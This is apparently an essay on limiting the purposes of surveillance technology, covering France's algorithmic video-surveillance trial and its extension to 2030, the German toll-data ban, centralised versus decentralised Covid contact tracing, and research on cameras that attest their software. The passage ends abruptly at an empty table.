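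Between April and December 2024, the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places, with some 800 cameras. Cannes used a product from Videtics, and the others used one from Wintics. The Comité d'évaluation found large differences between the eight kinds of detection.

| Situation | Performance |
|---|---|
| Forbidden area | Broadly satisfactory, but branches, animals and insects caused many false alerts at one Olympic site |
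| Wrong direction | Broadly satisfactory; a single step the wrong way could trigger an alert |
| Crowd density | Broadly satisfactory; SNCF reported 100% precision during the Olympics, with five gatherings detected at station entrances |
| Crowd movement | Too few cases to judge: two at SNCF, and one at RATP, during a Taylor Swift concert |
| Abandoned object | Uneven; SNCF judged 21 of 270 alerts relevant (8%), and the Cannes Film Festival produced no useful alert |
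| Weapon | Uneven; only Cannes tested it, with many false alerts from outstretched arms, bag straps and pushchairs |
| Fire | Very poor; car lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset set off alerts |
| Fallen person | Very poor; the Paris police dropped it after objects of a similar size set off alerts |

Of the 270 abandoned-object alerts in SNCF's figures, 168 were errors, most of them caused by station furniture, puddles or reflections. Another 81 correctly identified an unattended object, but it was cleaning equipment. The software also sometimes flagged people who were sitting still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects.

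The good score for crowd density warrants some caution because operators often set the threshold high, for example at more than five people per square metre, to spare their staff false alarms. A high threshold improves precision but increases the risk of missing a dangerous crowd. Operators rarely measured what the software missed, which would have required people to watch the same video and compare what they saw with what the software flagged. When overcrowding caused trouble at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to measure density had a view of it.

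The alerts led to very few interventions. SNCF wrote one offence report, for a person who had entered a closed tunnel, and police arrested someone first located through an alert on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. RATP issued no offence reports and the Cannes police made no arrests as a result of an alert. The software was less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary events because so many police officers and guards were already present.

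The committee concluded that neither the design nor the use of the experimental system, "as it stands", infringed civil liberties, but that the public had been poorly informed. The committee had good access overall, though at the start of the Games the Paris police failed to tell it in time about some sites, including Versailles. Its conclusion on civil liberties concerned a system tied to particular events, and it left the decision on the system's future to politicians.

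### From an Olympic trial to 2030

The government tried to extend the trial to the end of 2027 through an amendment to a transport security bill, before the evaluation had been widely debated. On 24 April 2025, the Constitutional Council struck down the amendment because it lacked even the indirect link to the original bill that the French constitution requires, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts in a submission on a later law. The rest of the bill became law as *Loi no 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025* (Journal officiel, 2025). The Council had ruled only on procedure, so the government could still propose the same extension in another bill.

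Article 35 of the bill on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps, which Parliament passed in early 2026, revived the trial until 2027. The original permission had already lapsed for a time, so the expiry clause had worked, but it had only forced Parliament to vote again.

The next extension came within months. The RIPOST law, whose French name refers to immediate responses to disturbances of public order, covers subjects from illegal raves to drug use by drivers. On 20 May 2026 the Sénat debated an article that would extend and widen the video trial. Parliament passed the law in July. On 14 August the Constitutional Council upheld most of it and struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). La Quadrature du Net's September assessment treats the video article, now numbered 50, as part of the law in force.

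### What the RIPOST law changed

The final text of 21 July 2026, published by the Assemblée nationale (the lower house of parliament), rewrites the opening paragraph of Article 10 and its rules on permits.

| | Law of May 2023 | RIPOST text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Security of sporting, recreational or cultural events exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety | Prevention of terrorism or serious threats to people's safety |
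| Places | Event venues, their surroundings, and the public transport and roads serving them | The same for exposed events of any kind, plus exposed buildings and public places chosen by the interior minister, and their surroundings |
| Users who act on alerts | National police, gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police, SNCF and RATP security | "Competent security services" |
| Length of permit | Up to one month | Up to one month for events; up to three months, renewable, in exceptional circumstances; as long as the camera permit for permanently exposed places |
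| Expiry | 31 March 2025 | 31 December 2030 |

The most important change is to the permitted purpose. Under the 2023 law, a station camera could use the software only while the station served an event. Now a station can qualify without an event if the minister considers it permanently exposed to serious risks. French camera permits can last five years, so a permit for such a place could cover the rest of the trial.

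The new description of the users is also less specific. A decree must still specify which staff may see the alerts, but the government can amend a decree without a vote in Parliament. The constitution limits how far the government can go. LDH (2025), a note by France's human rights league on the Winter Games bill, points out that the Constitutional Council forbids the state to delegate general policing powers to private parties.

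The law left most of the limits on the software in place, including the ban on facial recognition, the requirement of human control and the restriction to situations listed by decree. It also clarified that a permit must be suspended as soon as its conditions are no longer met. The function creep came mainly from the growing number of places and occasions for using the same tool.

### The case for more time and the case against

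Supporters point out that nobody sees most of the video live, since SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. Software that points staff to the right screen could help them reach a person on the tracks sooner. After the disorder at the Champions League final near Paris in May 2022, two Senate committees recommended a legal basis for counting people and detecting crowd movements.

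The other main argument was that the first trial had been too short. During work on the Winter Games bill, a speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale said that time had run out in 2024, and the evaluators had made the same complaint. Operators had about four months for early tests before the Games. At Cannes, weapon detection improved between the May festival and the Christmas market, after the city improved the cameras' placement and adjusted the settings.

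This is a good reason to continue testing, but a much weaker one for opening the trial to an unspecified number of places across the country. A permanent site would allow longer calibration than a weekend concert. Tests at a few stations, with planted suitcases and staged falls, would answer most of the open technical questions, and the evaluation committee had asked for staged tests.

Some senators wanted to go further than the government. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), a bill to bring algorithmic video surveillance into general use, reached the Senate on 12 May 2026, eight days before the RIPOST debate. The Assemblée nationale, the lower house, has also passed a bill to let shops use software that detects signs of theft, according to the text it published. A similar amendment to the RIPOST law failed in the joint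 committee of the two houses.

La Quadrature du Net sees this sequence as a "strategy of small steps", with each change modest enough to avoid a full debate. The trial is still called "experimental" although it now runs to the end of 2030. The group also argues that prefects interpret the risk requirement loosely, citing their approval of the software for Taylor Swift concerts, a music awards show and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. In September 2026, the group noted that the minister's list of places was still unknown and that nobody had said whether the evaluation committee would continue.

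In support of an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, its sponsors argued that poorly audited software could lead to discriminatory treatment in public places without any legal basis, and that wider use should wait for an evaluation. France's national human rights commission had earlier warned that people tend to follow a computer's recommendation. If so, the human check would provide less protection than the law assumes. SNCF's decision not to outline the suspicious object is one practical answer, because staff who see nothing wrong have no outline to defer to.

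The history supports part of La Quadrature du Net's argument. France has twice moved the expiry date since the first trial ended, and the second time it also widened the purpose, despite an evaluation that found only limited operational value. But Parliament made these changes in public texts that anyone can compare. San Diego residents had no such text to consult when the police began using the streetlights in 2018.

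### BriefCam and its facial recognition function

Police use of BriefCam, a program for searching recorded video, was much less visible. French law allows police to use such software in criminal investigations with judicial supervision, under separate rules from those for live analysis in Article 10. BriefCam also includes a facial recognition function.

CNIL opened an inquiry in November 2023, after the investigative site Disclose reported that the national police had been using the program for years. On 5 December 2024 it ordered the interior ministry and six communes to correct breaches. According to the Comité d'évaluation's summary of the decision, the police did not generally use facial recognition, but CNIL had been informed of one case of its use in a judicial investigation. The ministry did not recognise which legal rules applied to the software until 2023. It had sent CNIL some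 of the required declarations of compliance years late and had not sent others.

CNIL can inspect offices, question staff and examine settings and logs. An inspector could check whether facial recognition was switched on during a visit and, if the logs were complete, look for traces of past use. In December 2023 an emergency judge at the Conseil d'État refused to order a group of Normandy communes to stop using similar software, partly because facial recognition had not been activated. Residents, who lacked CNIL's powers, could not confirm this by examining the cameras.

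Article 10 requires technical checks. A national laboratory tested five competing products, and the state cybersecurity agency reviewed them. The software must automatically record its alerts. At Cannes, the analysis server had no outside connection, so even the supplier's engineers had to come in person for maintenance.

The law's technical requirements do not include attestation or a published measurement. As with Flock's filters, a measurement would have to cover the settings too, because Wintics' software could outline objects during calibration but not during live operation. The safest way to rule out facial recognition would be a reproducible build that omits it. A verifier would then need to check only that this build was running, rather than trust that nobody had changed a setting.

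### Live facial recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 sets a separate limit on any French government that wants to lift the ban on facial recognition. Article 5 forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, which includes comparing the faces of passers-by with a watch list. This ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It has three exceptions, each of which must be strictly necessary:

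- a targeted search for a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in the act, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A member state must pass its own law before it can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use by police in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Searching recordings afterwards, as BriefCam does, falls under looser rules. Software that counts a crowd identifies nobody, so the detections in Article 10 fall outside the ban.

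*Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026), an investigation into Toulouse's trial of a controversial program, quotes a speaker who was asked to imagine a future law for terrorism and other extreme cases. The speaker said that, given a person's photograph, they were technologically ready to detect that person live when he or she passed a street camera. If that is right, only the legal ban prevents such detection.

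### Germany's lorry-toll law

Germany has had a stricter purpose limit for much longer. Since January 2005 it has charged lorries for using its motorways. On-board units record their routes, and roadside equipment photographs vehicles and reads their plates to catch those that have not paid. These records would be useful to detectives, but the toll law allows their use only for running and enforcing the toll. It expressly forbids anyone to transfer, use or seize them under other legislation.

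In 2003 a local court in Gummersbach decided that investigators could obtain toll data. The Bundestag, the German parliament, responded in 2004 by making the ban explicit, and a regional court in Magdeburg applied it against prosecutors in 2006. Under the ban, a judge does not have to weigh the seriousness of the crime or decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. Statisticians can still use anonymised toll data, and the federal statistics office uses them to publish a lorry traffic index as an early sign of economic activity.

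Politicians and police have repeatedly asked for an exception. Interior minister Wolfgang Schäuble did so in 2005, after a lorry driver killed a car park attendant. Between 2008 and 2013 another lorry driver fired hundreds of shots at vehicles on German motorways. Because of the ban, the federal police could not search the toll records, so they collected similar information with their own plate readers along the roads and eventually identified the driver.

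In 2017 German and Austrian investigators used toll records from Austria, where the law allowed it, to identify a lorry driver who had murdered two women, one in each country. Police representatives cited the case in renewed calls to open the German data to police, but the prohibition was still in force in 2025, twenty years after the toll began. It has held without any technical barrier to searching the records, and the Bundestag could end it with an ordinary vote.

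## Two designs for Covid contact tracing

Germany's toll law protects records that already exist, whereas some engineers tried during the Covid pandemic to avoid creating a central record at all. Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person may have exposed, so they can get tested or stay at home. In 2020 governments wanted to use phones for this, because interviews were slow and few patients could name the strangers who had sat near them on a train.

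The tracing apps were not AI systems, but they allow an unusually close comparison because they served the same purpose in the same period. Some relied on a promise or a law to limit what else the authorities could do with the data, while others relied on their architecture.

### TraceTogether

Singapore's app, TraceTogether, used Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Each phone broadcast a frequently changing number and recorded the numbers it received from nearby phones. A central server issued these numbers. The server held a permanent pseudonym for every user and derived the changing numbers from it, according to *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (Troncoso, Payer and colleagues, 2020), the white paper of a rival project.

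The record of encounters stayed on the phone until its owner tested positive and agreed to upload it. The health ministry could then decode each number in the record, then identify and warn the user it belonged to. Each upload also showed when the patient had met these people and for how long. The authorities could combine uploads to map who had met whom, including people who had never tested positive. Anyone with the server's keys and a Bluetooth receiver outside a building could also work out which users had passed by.

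Ministers said they would use the data only for contact tracing. An opposition MP dated these blanket assurances to mid-2020 at the latest, in a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021). But on 4 January 2021, a minister of state told Parliament that the Criminal Procedure Code empowered police to obtain "any data" for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether's (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). CSIS's *Singapore's Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* adds that this also applied to SafeEntry, the national check-in system, and BluePass, a tracing device for migrant workers.

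Neither the app nor the code had changed, so the promise had been wrong from the start. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of digital government, told Parliament that he had forgotten about the code when he gave his assurances. In *TraceTogether and police investigations*, an MP's account of the exchange, Giam (2021) warned that the disclosure could put people off the app and so weaken the response to the virus.

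The government admitted its error within days but kept police access. Smart Nation and Digital Government Office's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) argued that police must be able to use the data when someone has committed a serious crime. Balakrishnan called it "unconscionable" to inhibit police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021). This argument is hard to reject once there is a record that might identify a killer. German police made a similar argument about the toll data.

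The law that followed began as an urgent bill on 1 February. Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) limited public bodies to contact tracing and let police use the data only for seven categories of serious offence:

- unlawful use or possession of firearms, explosives, corrosive substances or dangerous weapons;
- terrorism;
- causing or concealing a death, or deliberately causing life-threatening injuries;
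- drug offences punishable with death;
- escape from custody, if the fugitive is likely to cause imminent harm;
- kidnapping and hostage-taking;
- serious sexual assault.

An official who used the data for anything else faced a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison or both. The bill overrode other statutes, covered data already collected and let people refuse an unlawful order to hand over data. Once the minister decided that a system was no longer needed, its administrator had to stop collecting data and delete what it held.

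This limit was much more precise than the original promise. Ministers could not add offences to the list by decree, but a later parliament could add them, as France's parliament did with the permitted uses of video analysis. The bill did not require police to publish how often they used the data, so residents had little way to check whether police kept to the limit.

### Luca and the restaurant in Mainz

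German law had no such list of exceptions. The authorities could use contact data collected for infection control only for contact tracing. Some of this data came from Luca, an app guests used to check in at restaurants and bars. It recorded their full name, address, telephone number and length of stay, according to The Local.

On 29 November 2021 a man fell outside a restaurant in Mainz, suffered severe head injuries and later died. Police and prosecutors, looking for witnesses, asked the local health department for the restaurant's data from the Luca app. The department obtained the details of 21 guests from the app's operator and passed them on, and police then questioned the guests. *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit Rheinland-Pfalz, 2022), a statement by the state's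 data protection commissioner, said that the authorities had either not known the law or ignored it. The authorities conceded that the transfer was unlawful, and the prosecutors apologised.

The health department reportedly simulated an infection at the restaurant because police asked it to (Murphy, 2022, *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police*). If so, the department's data request would have looked to the operator like ordinary contact tracing. A false reason typed into Flock's search box works the same way.

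### How the decentralised design works

Troncoso and colleagues, a group of mostly European academics, published their alternative, DP-3T, in April 2020. A week later Apple and Google announced exposure notification, a very similar system for iPhones and Android phones on which health authorities could build their own apps. Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out the following steps.

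1. **Create identifiers.** Every 24 hours the phone generates a random 16-byte key, K. From K it derives 144 identifiers, one for each ten-minute interval of the day. In simplified form, the identifier for interval *j* is AES(HKDF(K), *j*). HKDF derives a second key from K, and AES encrypts the interval's number with it. Without K, nobody can feasibly tell that two identifiers came from the same phone.
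2. **Exchange them.** The phone broadcasts its current identifier over Bluetooth and stores those it receives. It also notes the signal strength, a rough guide to distance, but not the location.
3. **Report a positive test.** If the owner tests positive and agrees, the phone uploads its own recent daily keys, typically for up to 14 days. Fourteen keys take up only 224 bytes. A server adds them to a public list. The keys of people who never test positive stay on their phones.
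4. **Match on the phone.** Other phones download the new keys at least once a day, recompute the identifiers and look for them among those they have stored. The phone warns its owner if the contact was long and close enough to pass a threshold set by the health authority.

The crucial difference from TraceTogether is in the third step, where a patient using exposure notification uploads the keys to the numbers their phone has sent, rather than the numbers it has received. These keys reveal nothing about who was nearby, whereas TraceTogether's server could turn the received numbers into a list of contacts.

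### Later uses that remained possible

Police who seized the whole exposure notification server would find random keys that anyone could already download. They could not extract a restaurant's guest list, a map of social contacts or the names of people who had received a warning. 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) made this point about Mainz, noting that the Apple-Google system does not track locations. Luca served a different purpose, which was to record visits to venues. TraceTogether is the fairer comparison because, like the Apple-Google system, it detected phones that had been close together.

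The phones still held evidence of contact. If investigators extracted the data from two suspects' phones, they could compare one phone's keys with the identifiers stored on the other and show that the phones had recently been close together. They needed both phones to do this, so they could not use the method to search a whole population. The cryptography also could not stop an employer from demanding to see whether a worker's app showed a warning.

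People who tested positive gave up some protection. Someone with Bluetooth receivers around a town could record passing identifiers, wait for the patients' keys to appear, and work out which sightings belonged to the same phone. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), which draws on an analysis by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, argues that DP-3T reveals too much about infected people and protects them less than the people it warns.

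The designers replied that any warning tells its recipient that someone nearby was infected. A determined user of a centralised app could also identify that person by opening many accounts and using each for a short time. They added that tracking passers-by in this way would break several European laws. Such laws offer some protection against a curious neighbour, but less against a government that can change them.

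In DP-3T's lowest-bandwidth version, a patient's key linked all the identifiers their phone had broadcast during the infectious period. Apple and Google's design limited the linking to one day at a time, and DP-3T's most private version removed it. At Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases a day, the most private version would have required every phone to download about 17 megabytes daily, compared with 0.2 for the lowest-bandwidth version.

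### What health authorities lost

Bambauer and Ray argue that putting privacy above everything else produced a tool that rarely warned its users. A warning went out only if the infected person had the app, got a test and chose to report the result. This criticism is partly unfair to the decentralised design, because TraceTogether also needed patients to have the app and agree to an upload. But Singapore's officials could then identify and contact people who had been exposed, whereas health authorities using exposure notification had to wait for people to come forward. They also couldn't use it to locate outbreaks or check that patients were isolating.

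Troncoso and colleagues had listed most of these uses as "non-goals" early on. They saw the app as a supplement to interviews, which could still collect names and places. In their view, catching a few irresponsible patients did not justify tracking everyone else. They also doubted the data's value to researchers, since being close to someone does not show who infected whom.

Nobody knows how many infections the lost data might have prevented. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Answers in the App Store* (2023) found that contact tracing apps had some positive effect on the epidemic, but that their overall impact on public health was unclear because there was too little evidence and independent research. The design probably contributed to this gap, because an app that gives officials little data also leaves evaluators little to study.

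### Two companies and their updates

Apple and Google controlled what health authorities could build with their exposure notification system. Under the terms in their *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020), only public health authorities could use the system, and their apps could not request access to a phone's location. According to Silicon UK's *Android ‘Exposes’ Covid-19 Contact Tracing Data*, the companies blocked an update from Britain's National Health Service that would have let users share some data with a central server. Early versions of the system gave apps only summaries of each exposure, so several European apps had to query it repeatedly to calculate a daily risk, which delayed warnings by up to eight hours.

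Sharon (2020) argues in *Blind-sided by privacy?* that the focus on privacy distracted people from this transfer of power, in which unelected companies came to shape public health policy. Knodel (2021) notes that the companies alone would decide whether to shut the system down, although they had promised to do so region by region once it was no longer needed. DP-3T's designers were less concerned. One of them, Marcel Salathé, called supporting the Apple-Google system a "no-brainer" because it contained most of what they had proposed.

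The power to refuse Britain's update also upheld the purpose limit there. Two companies stopped an elected government from collecting more data. People who welcome that result are relying on companies that could have decided to allow the update.

Apple and Google could also have changed the design themselves. Sharon cites Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a privacy researcher, who warned that building contact tracing into the operating system created a dormant capacity for mass surveillance, and that the companies could easily turn it into a centralised system. The DP-3T white paper assumes that developers will not alter the app to collect more data because others would detect the change. This is plausible for an app with published source code, but much of the contact tracing ran inside Apple's and Google's software, and users had no attestation to check whether an update still followed the published protocol.

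### The Android log

An error by Google showed how long a departure from the design could go unnoticed. On 19 February 2021, nine months after the system's release, researchers at the privacy firm AppCensus told Google that Android was copying the identifiers it sent and received into the phone's system log, which other software uses to diagnose crashes. AppCensus' *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data* explains that apps from the Play Store could not normally read this log, but many apps that manufacturers had preinstalled could. On one Samsung model, 89 of 131 preinstalled apps had permission to read it.

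A company that collected one phone's log could compare it with the public list of keys and learn whether the owner had reported a positive test. A company with many logs could work out who had met whom. The log also recorded each nearby phone's temporary Bluetooth address, and some companies keep databases of where they have seen such addresses. A company could combine the two to reconstruct people's movements. iPhone users were also at risk, because Android phones near them logged their identifiers.

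AppCensus found no evidence that any company had done this, and stressed that the fault lay in Google's implementation, not in decentralised tracing. One of its founders said Google could fix the flaw by deleting a single line of code. The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private—But It Wasn’t* (2021) reports that Google first judged the flaw too minor for a reward. A Google spokesperson later said that the identifiers did not reveal a user's location, that the company had no indication of misuse and that it was rolling out a fix to phones. AppCensus' other founder said Google had dismissed the warnings until journalists called.

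The protocol kept the contacts off the central server, as intended. But the claim that they never left the phone depended on what every other program with access to them did. Researchers could test this claim because they could buy the same phones as everyone else and read the logs.

### From phones to cameras

The design of exposure notification protected contact data from police in a way that Singapore's promise and Germany's statute did not. There was no central record of contacts for police to request, whatever the crime or their reason. A new law can open existing records, as Singapore's could have done for any offence Parliament chose to add, but it can't recover encounters that no server received. It can at most order an update that collects more data from then on, which gives people time to notice and switch the system off.

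This design does not transfer directly to cameras. To warn someone of an exposure, a phone only needs to detect that it has been near another phone, and random numbers are enough for that. A camera captures faces and number plates before its software can discard them. Someone then has to check that the software does discard them, which is hard for passers-by because they cannot inspect the camera. They also cannot switch it off, whereas phone owners could turn off the contact-tracing app or refuse to install it.

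For some purposes, a city can choose a sensor that never receives the sensitive data. A wire loop under the road can count cars without recording faces or plates. But to find a stolen car, a camera has to read the plate of every passing car, at least briefly.

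## Cameras that attest their software to passers-by

Pedestrians usually have to take the operator's word for what a street camera does. In 2010, Winkler and Rinner of Klagenfurt University in Austria built a camera that could provide evidence of what it was doing. Their paper, *User-Based Attestation for Trustworthy Visual Sensor Networks*, describes how a pedestrian holds a tablet up to the lens and, a few seconds later, reads on the tablet's screen whether the camera is streaming video.

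In *Securing Embedded Smart Cameras with Trusted Computing*, Winkler and Rinner (2011) also designed attestation for the organisations that run cameras. They assumed the control room was trustworthy and protected its video from outside attackers. Under a purpose limit, residents need to check the control room itself, so the version for pedestrians is more relevant here.

### From boot code to a plain answer

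The Klagenfurt design gives each camera a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap, standard security chip that stores measurements and signs them on request. When the camera starts up, each piece of software measures the next before handing over control:

1. Code in read-only memory, which nobody can change, measures the bootloader.
2. The bootloader measures the Linux kernel and its start-up parameters.
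3. The next measurement covers the entire file system, which the camera then opens as read-only.
4. A management program inside that file system measures each vision program before starting it.

Measuring the file system as a single block means a verifier has only a few values to check, instead of one for every driver and library.

Even a short list of hashes means nothing to a pedestrian, so the design adds a reviewer, a third party that both sides trust. The manufacturer or operator sends the reviewer its programs together with their source code. The reviewer works out what each program does and records the result beside its measurement. When a tablet later forwards a camera's signed measurements, the reviewer looks them up and returns a signed verdict with one of three properties:

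- the camera streams full video;
- it streams video with the moving regions encrypted;
- it does not stream video.

A pedestrian can understand these answers, but they are too coarse to enforce a purpose limit. A program that counts pedestrians and a face recogniser that sends out only names would both get the third label. Winkler and Rinner also envisaged attesting other properties, such as which statistics a camera gathers, and a city would need those to show that its camera only counts people.

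The second label also depends on who holds the keys. In the 2011 design for operators, the control room can decrypt the hidden regions. The camera can encrypt them under several keys so that two or more operators must cooperate to see them, but those operators may all work for the same police force.

### Why the camera has to read two barcodes

The tablet and the camera communicate partly visually. The exchange has two phases, and each begins when the tablet displays a barcode.

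1. The tablet displays a barcode containing a request for attestation, a nonce N₁ and the tablet's wireless address. The pedestrian points the screen at the camera.
2. The camera finds the barcode in its own picture. Its TPM signs N₁ and the stored measurements with an identity key, and the camera sends the result to the tablet over Wi-Fi.
3. The tablet checks with the reviewer that the identity key belongs to a TPM in this camera network and that the measurements match approved software.
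4. The tablet displays another barcode, with a new nonce N₂ and a request for a signed picture.
5. The camera takes a picture of the barcode. The TPM signs the picture with a signing key that cannot leave the chip, and uses the identity key from step 2 to certify that signing key.
6. The tablet verifies the signature and the certificate, then reads the barcode in the picture and checks that it contains N₂.

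After step 3 the pedestrian knows that some camera in the network is running approved software. It may not be the camera overhead, which could have relayed N₁ to an untampered camera across town. Security researchers call this a cuckoo attack.

The second phase makes the attack harder because the tampered camera needs a signed picture that shows N₂. Approved software signs only pictures its own sensor has just captured, and does not accept pictures over the network for signing. The untampered camera across town has never captured the tablet, so it has no such picture to sign. Both replies must be tied to the same identity key, so the tampered camera cannot combine the other camera's attestation with a picture it has signed itself.

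Other ways of identifying the right device suit cameras poorly. A short-range radio link to the TPM works over a few centimetres, which is too short for a camera on a pole. A printed barcode on the housing is easy to replace. A screen could identify the device instead, but a camera has little other use for one.

A determined operator could still cheat the protocol, because it proves only that an approved camera saw the barcode, not that the camera on the pole is approved. The operator could keep an approved camera in a back room, facing a monitor that shows the tampered street camera's feed. The approved camera would then photograph N₂ on the monitor and sign it. Timing would not expose the trick, because the exchange takes seconds and a video link adds only a fraction of a second.

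### Time and distance

The prototype combined a 480 MHz processor with an ordinary webcam, and the pedestrian's device was a Nokia tablet with a 4.1-inch screen. The camera had no physical TPM, so software emulated one. With the emulator, both phases together took about 1 second. Winkler and Rinner also timed the same commands on two real chips and estimated totals of about 1.9 seconds with the faster chip and 3.3 seconds with the slower one. The slower chip was the only one they found with a suitable connection for small devices.

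These figures are minimums because they exclude the reviewer's response time and the time the camera takes to detect each barcode. To save computing power, the camera checked only one frame every five seconds for a barcode, so the two barcodes could add up to ten seconds, which is still tolerable for someone who really wants to know.

Distance is the bigger obstacle. The camera could read the 5 cm barcode from up to 40 cm away. Using a tablet with a 12-inch screen extended this to just over 130 cm, and Winkler and Rinner suggested mounting the tablet on a telescopic pole. They saw some benefit in the short range, because a neighbouring camera could not read the barcode by mistake. Few pedestrians will carry a pole, but they expected the main users to be technically minded people whose opinion others follow. One such person could check a street's cameras and inform everyone else who uses the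 street.

*Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (Jakkamsetti, Kim and Tsudik, 2023) describes PAISA, a system in which a device regularly broadcasts a signed message listing its sensors, their purpose and the result of a check on its software. Phones can receive the message over Wi-Fi from up to 100 metres away. A protected part of the processor keeps broadcasting even if an attacker controls the rest of the device's software. In a follow-up design, *DB-PAISA* (2024), the device waits for a request from a phone, so it need not broadcast when nobody is nearby.

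PAISA's longer range makes it harder to tie an announcement to a particular device. An attacker can pick up a broadcast in one place and repeat it in another, which Jakkamsetti and colleagues consider nearly impossible to prevent, although they offer a partial remedy. Someone standing under three cameras who receives an announcement also has to work out which one sent it. PAISA is therefore better than the barcode for discovering that sensors are nearby, but worse for checking a particular one.

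### Trusting the operator, the reviewer and the tablet

Winkler and Rinner assume that nobody physically tampers with the camera, relying on a suitable enclosure to prevent it. This assumption is reasonable for vandals but much less so for the operator, who owns the enclosure and sets up the camera's keys before installing it.

Later work at Klagenfurt made the keys harder to extract. Haider and Rinner, in *Private Space Monitoring with SoC-based Smart Cameras*, derived them from tiny manufacturing differences in the camera's own chip. When the camera is off, it holds no readable copy of the keys, and tampering with the chip leaves evidence. Their prototype protected 30 frames a second at 640 × 480, with very little extra circuitry. This ties a key to a chip, but it cannot show which pole the chip is on. The design is also meant for private homes, where the camera's owner checks the signatures.

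The 2010 design also needs the cooperation of the operator, who has to buy cameras with the right chip and submit their software for review. Winkler and Rinner expected operators to agree because attestation would make the public more willing to accept cameras. That might well persuade a city, since San Diego switched off its streetlight cameras in 2020 after residents objected. But a police force that hopes to find new uses for its footage has a reason to refuse. Jakkamsetti and colleagues observed in 2023 that manufacturers have no strong incentive to adopt this kind of security research either.

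The reviewer has the most power in the scheme. It certifies the cameras' identity keys, judges the software and answers every query, so a careless or dishonest reviewer could label a face recogniser "does not stream video" and no pedestrian would notice. It could also record which cameras people ask about. Publishing the source code with a reproducible build would let outsiders repeat the reviewer's work, but the 2010 design requires the manufacturer to show the code only to the reviewer. The pedestrian also has to trust the tablet to display the verdict accurately.

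### Restricting which software can read the sensor

Attestation does not stop an attacker who gets in after start-up from using other software to read the sensor. *Privacy-from-Birth* (De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) presents VERSA, a design that blocks such access in hardware, even if the attacker controls all the software on the device.

By default, no program can read the sensor. A separate computer, the controller, has to approve each program by sending a token

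T = HMAC(KDF(c, K), S),

where S is the program's code, K is a secret key that the controller shares with the device, and c is a number that rises with every request. KDF derives a one-time key from c and K, and HMAC uses that key to compute a fingerprint of the program. The device performs the same calculation on the code in its memory. If the results match, the program may run once.

While the approved program runs, a small circuit beside the processor monitors which instruction it is executing and which memory address it is reading. If any other code tries to read the sensor, or anything interrupts the approved program, the circuit resets the device, and the start-up code erases the device's working memory. The approved program must erase its own traces before it finishes. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues supported these guarantees with computer-checked proofs.

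VERSA protects the people being filmed from hackers, but not from the controller. If the city holds K, it can approve a face recogniser whenever it likes. If the city instead gave K to a data protection authority, it would need the authority's approval for every new program. Since each token allows only one run, the authority could also limit how often the city ran each program. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues do not propose this arrangement, but their design would allow it.

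SensorGuard-RV, which Noori and Shepherd (2026) presented in November, protects data on their way from the sensor to the program. On an ordinary device, readings pass through drivers, shared connections and memory, where malicious software can copy or replace them. In SensorGuard-RV, trusted start-up software configures the sensor and then sets a switch that stays fixed until the next reset. After that, only a dedicated circuit can communicate with the sensor. The circuit encrypts each reading and adds a tag that reveals any alteration. A new processor instruction checks the tag, rejects replays, and then decrypts the reading directly into a register, the processor's innermost storage.

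The protection ends at that register. SensorGuard-RV does not attest the program that uses the reading, so a camera built this way could deliver protected pictures to the wrong program. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the board, so it would not detect a wire that copies the signal before the circuit encrypts it.

### Showing which neural network produced a result

A camera that counts people typically runs a neural network, and residents may want evidence that the approved network produced a particular count. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, June 2026) describes a way to provide that evidence on small, cheap processors.

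The network's supplier installs it with the code that reads the camera. When a user requests a result, a protected part of the processor checks the request, switches off interrupts and lets the program run to the end. It then signs a statement covering the program, the network's identity, the run number and the result. A verifier can check the statement without seeing the picture. The statement shows that the counting program took a picture and produced a count of 14, whereas ordinary attestation would show only that the program had been loaded.

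But the statement covers only that one run, and other software may have read the camera just before or after it. VERSA's hardware could block those reads, so a city that wanted to enforce a purpose limit would benefit from combining the two designs.

Kiri and colleagues also had a different aim, which was to keep a company's valuable network secret while proving that it ran. A member of the public would learn the network's identifier but could not examine the network itself, so someone else would have to vouch that it only counts people. The design relies on the supplier to write a program that reads the camera correctly and does not leak data.

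The designs vary widely in their overhead and test platforms. Two of the teams used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange for experiments. The number of lookup tables, or basic logic blocks, that a design uses on the chip is a rough measure of how much circuitry it adds.

| Design | Test platform | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
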